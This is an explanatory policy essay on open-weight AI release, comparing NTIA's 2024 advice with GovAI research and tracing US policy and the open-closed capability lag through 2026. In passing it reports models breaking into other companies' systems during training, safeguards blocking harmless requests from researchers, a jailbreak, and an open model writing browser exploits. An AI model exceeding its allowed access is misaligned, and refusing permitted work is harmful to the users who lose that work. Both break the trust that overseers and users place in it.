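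The usual remedy for favouritism is to let someone other than the developer decide who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not depend on the company they were criticising. Seger and colleagues suggest a body with members from several sectors, and Shevlane would let governments set minimum levels of access for researchers. All of these would help, but they would also create a new gatekeeper, and someone would have to make sure that it was competent and fair.

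Small academic laboratories may build a model but lack the money and staff to run a monitored service. Shevlane proposes a shared hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use each model. This would save each laboratory from building its own system. It would also put many valuable models in one place, so the hub would need strong security and a way to appeal its decisions.

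The hardest problem in staged release is knowing when to stop. Anthony Barrett's comment to NTIA would allow developers to publish weights after enough time without substantial harm, but somebody still has to decide how long is enough, how much harm is substantial, and how hard to look for it. Without answers, a developer can postpone the last stage forever or treat each stage as a formality. The developer should therefore say before the first stage what it will measure, which results would delay or cancel the next stage, and who will judge them.

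### One model in two versions

Anthropic's releases in 2026 combined both ideas. In the spring, the company gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos model because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough. Less than three months later it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The safeguards had changed by then, so this stage had a clearer condition than GPT-2's. An open-weight release could not have met that condition, because users could have removed the safeguards.

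Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June launch of two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone, but a less capable model answers questions on certain dangerous topics. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted and was released at first to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that they sometimes caught harmless requests. The average probably understates the burden on biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work is more likely to trigger the safeguards.

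Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both versions for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government appeared worried about a jailbreak. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. In effect, it argued that the marginal risk was small. Anthropic later restored access.

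Nobody could have withdrawn open weights like this. The ability to withdraw a model is the main attraction of structured access for anyone who worries about irreversible mistakes. But people who favour open weights can reasonably cite the same episode, since customers who had done nothing wrong lost a tool they were using, with almost no warning, because of an order that gave no details of the threat.

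Anthropic kept the two versions in its September and November updates. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. This is close to what Shevlane described in 2022, with software controls on the general version and vetting for the other. Anthropic still runs the vetting and sells both versions, so the objection about gatekeepers applies in full.

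### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers would have less need for controlled access if safeguards kept working after a model's weights were published. In 2022 Shevlane called control over software on other people's computers "an uphill struggle", but listed several early attempts. One replaces the model with a smaller copy that is harder to fine-tune. Another adds weights that have no effect unless someone alters them, in which case the model's performance collapses. A third encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, although such a model is no longer really open.

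A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Seger and colleagues describe an early case. Users could easily switch off the safety filter in the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, so its developer, Stability AI, removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this approach to language models, filtering their training text to build in safeguards that resist tampering. The experiment with biological text described earlier suggests that this can work better than protections added after training.

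This is likely because ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves most of its knowledge intact. An attacker with a filtered model has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which will stop many people but not a well-equipped group. Filtering also does not stop a model from using a dangerous document pasted into the prompt. It has to happen before training, so it cannot repair an existing model.

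Filtering also works only if the developer can separate dangerous text from useful text. This is easier for biological weapons, where much of the worrying material is specialised, than for hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same programming skills.

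## What NTIA concluded and how far it matches GovAI's position

In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, watch for signs of serious risk, and stay ready to intervene. It considered making staged release or structured access compulsory, but recommended neither. It thought the evidence of marginal risk was too weak to justify restrictions, and that a ban would make better evidence harder to get because fewer outsiders could study the models. It did not rule out restrictions on later models.

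### Three approaches

NTIA weighed three approaches: restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness.

The government could restrict weights by banning the publication of some models, controlling exports, licensing the firms that receive weights, or making developers widen access in stages. NTIA thought restrictions might keep people who want to build weapons from getting models trained on biological data, and might slow down rival states. But they would hamper safety research and could drive developers to countries with looser rules. Restrictions on large models would miss the small image models that people already use to make sexual images of children, and foreign developers could keep publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights as speech, as some courts have held for open-source software.

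Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and let it target particular risks. NTIA expected it to be expensive, to burden small companies, and to waste money if officials did it badly.

Accepting openness would cost developers the least, and the government could go further and promote it with subsidies or purchasing rules. Small firms and academics would benefit, but officials would learn less about the risks, and the government might have to pay for any damage.

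NTIA chose monitoring but took something from the third approach as well, since it also suggested subsidies for open models.

### How the monitoring would work

NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It proposed a cycle of three steps:

1. Collect evidence. The government would encourage audits of the most capable closed models, and require them where it had the authority, because open models tend to gain the same abilities later. It would decide which models need testing before their developers publish the weights. For each risk, experts would choose indicators to watch and a threshold for each indicator.
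2. Evaluate the evidence. Officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the time between an ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones.
3. Act on the evaluation. If an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access to models. It could also act elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials.

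NTIA did not want to rely on the executive order's size condition to decide which models to watch. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, falls outside the order's definition, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

An appendix gives an example about weapons. Experts would track how much education a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal restrictions, the responsible agency would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the law already regulated those materials heavily, the agency would do nothing. If an average adult could make the weapon despite heavy regulation of the materials, the only option in NTIA's grid would be to restrict models.

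NTIA meant the grid as an illustration, but the grid partly solves the problem of the drifting baseline. Its levels stay the same however many open models developers release, so a series of small advances would eventually cross one. The problem could still return at the third step, where NTIA counts only marginal risk, which by its own definition excludes whatever existing open models make possible.

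### Where NTIA and GovAI agree and differ

GovAI's researchers and NTIA both asked how much risk open weights add, and thought existing models are a poor guide to future ones. Seger and colleagues concluded from forecasts that developers should hold back some highly capable models, at least at first, while NTIA concluded that the government should monitor closed models for early warning.

Staged release plays a smaller part in NTIA's advice than in GovAI's paper. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to offer successive versions of a model through an API and learn from them before publishing any weights. NTIA described staging and listed compulsory staging among the possible restrictions, but did not recommend that developers adopt it voluntarily. The omission is strange because voluntary staging needs no new law and would produce some of the evidence NTIA lacked.

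NTIA and Seger and colleagues are closer on structured access for researchers, since both wanted independent researchers to be able to study certain closed models. But NTIA treated limiting the general public to a hosted service as a restriction to impose only if needed, while Seger and colleagues considered it a sensible way to release a model whose weights were too dangerous to publish.

NTIA and GovAI differ most over the burden of proof. The GovAI paper advises developers of highly capable models to withhold the weights at first, though they might publish them later. NTIA wrote that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk", which leaves developers free to publish unless the government can make a case against it.

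This difference arises partly because the GovAI paper mostly advises developers, whereas NTIA was deciding what the government should forbid. A company can choose to hold back a model that it has every right to publish. NTIA's proposed testing before release would also make some developers produce evidence. But when the evidence is unclear, NTIA's rule allows the weights to be released, which can't be reversed. Demanding strong evidence is reasonable before a lasting ban on a whole class of models, given the harm to research and the arguments about free speech, but it is harder to justify before a delay of a few months that the government could lift at any time.

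### What NTIA took from GovAI

Agreement on these points does not show that GovAI persuaded NTIA. None of the 286 endnotes in NTIA's report cites a comment from GovAI. NTIA quotes 17 other commenters, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, to support its use of marginal risk. It credits Anthony Barrett's comment for staged release and RAND's for structured access.

NTIA used research from GovAI and people connected with it. It cites the paper by Seger and colleagues in three endnotes, for the points that users can strip safeguards from open weights, that protections for hosted models do not reliably work on open ones, and that a jailbreak can carry over from one model to another. These are facts about risk, and NTIA does not cite the paper for its recommendations. NTIA also cites *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) once. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, works at GovAI.

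The policy chapter draws more clearly on Shevlane's paper on structured access. NTIA borrowed Shevlane's wording when it suggested official guidance on "what capabilities should be made available, in what form, and to whom", in a passage on restrictions it did not yet think necessary. GovAI's submission may have influenced officials who did not cite it, but nothing in the report shows that it did.

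### What each side had asked for

Supporters of openness got most of what they had asked for in their comments of March 2024. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, had urged policymakers to remember earlier arguments over encryption. It said restrictions on open models would slow innovation and reduce competition without addressing the risks. GitHub had written that the available evidence of marginal risk did not support government restrictions, which is very close to what NTIA found. Neither got a lasting commitment, because NTIA left open the possibility of compulsory audits and future restrictions.

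NTIA planned the monitoring that people who wanted limits had asked for, but did not adopt the limits. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended developing better ways to monitor AI and forecast when highly capable systems might arrive, which NTIA's plan largely does. Its other main recommendation was to stop the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, which NTIA put off until there was more evidence.

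MIRI had the most reason to be disappointed. NTIA dealt with MIRI's main concern, the loss of control over autonomous systems, in an endnote. There it called the risk "as-yet speculative" and said that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently. That was fair in 2024 but is no longer true. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

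### How much warning closed models give

NTIA's plan depends heavily on the open-closed lag. When a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, the lag is roughly the time left to act before people can download a model with the same ability. Commenters in 2024 disagreed about how long the lag was, and some, including Meta, thought no general estimate was possible. The research group Epoch AI has since measured it with an index that combines many tests, and other estimates cover only cyber capabilities.

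| Date of estimate | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Center for AI Policy, quoted by NTIA | Benchmark results | About 18 months |
| 2024 | Unlearn.AI, quoted by NTIA | Performance as people rate it | 6 to 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
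| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

These figures measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private figure is probably the better guide to what the models can do.

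Some of the 2024 evidence was also weak. Stability AI told NTIA that open models' lag behind closed ones had fallen from about 28 months to about eight. But it got the first number by treating GPT-2 as a closed model, although OpenAI had published the full weights within nine months of announcing it. The lag may well have shortened since then, but that comparison greatly exaggerates how much.

Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag of open models behind closed ones, but open models stayed close behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and the spring of 2026.

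A lag of four to ten months leaves little time for policymaking. NTIA's inquiry took nine months, from the executive order to the report, and produced only advice. If a government started a similar inquiry after seeing a dangerous ability in a closed model, open-weight models might have the same ability before the inquiry finished. To act in time, the government would have to agree on the thresholds and responses in advance, as NTIA proposed.

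NTIA thought the marginal risk of open-weight models in cybersecurity was unclear, and a later case bears on that judgment. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report on GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users in an update, and turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. This shows a serious ability in a model anyone can download, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, which also depends on how easily attackers could do the same with closed models or by hand.

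### US policy since the report

When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, he ended its requirement that developers of certain dual-use models give the government the results of their safety tests. NTIA had counted on that requirement for evidence.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the new administration moved from monitoring open weights towards promoting them. It left the decision to publish with developers, and it asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. But it also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the government's AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

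Testing became more prominent in 2026. Xinhua reports that in June Trump signed an order that lets the government see certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for these reviews. It covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and developers submit them voluntarily. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

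Testing closed models first fits NTIA's idea of using them as an early warning, but exempting open models does not, because NTIA also wanted some of them tested before release. Xinhua adds that open models could face review later if their abilities improve sharply, but a later review would come too late to stop the spread of a model whose weights are already public. If the government can review only some models before release, open models deserve at least as much attention as closed ones, because their developers can never withdraw them.

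The government has used stronger powers against closed models. The Commerce Department, NTIA's parent, issued the export control directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the directive required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access. NTIA had named export law as one possible basis for restricting weights.

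Federal support for open models is uneven. The Energy Department promotes them through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. But the White House left open-weight AI off its August 2026 list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

The government appears to have built only parts of the monitoring system that NTIA described. CAISI has assessed individual open models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and officials should learn something from the voluntary reviews about what open models will be able to do next. But the table's lag estimates for 2025 and 2026 come from a British government institute and a private research group. The government also lacks a public list of risks, with thresholds and planned responses. Without one, outsiders cannot tell what evidence would lead the government to restrict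 a model, and officials would have to decide that during the few months of lag.

China's lead in open models has changed the argument about restrictions. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and argues that an American ban would leave the market to China without removing the danger. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards. The argument against a ban is strong when Chinese models are already as capable as the American model, but weaker when the American model is well ahead, because publishing it would give everyone abilities that no open model yet offers. Hedlin's plan also relies on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, which researchers have only begun to develop.

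Supporters of openness still think restrictions are possible. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told NTIA in 2024 that the government should consider specific policies only as it came to understand the marginal risk better. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the group was urging lawmakers to preserve access to these models, citing lower AI costs among their benefits.
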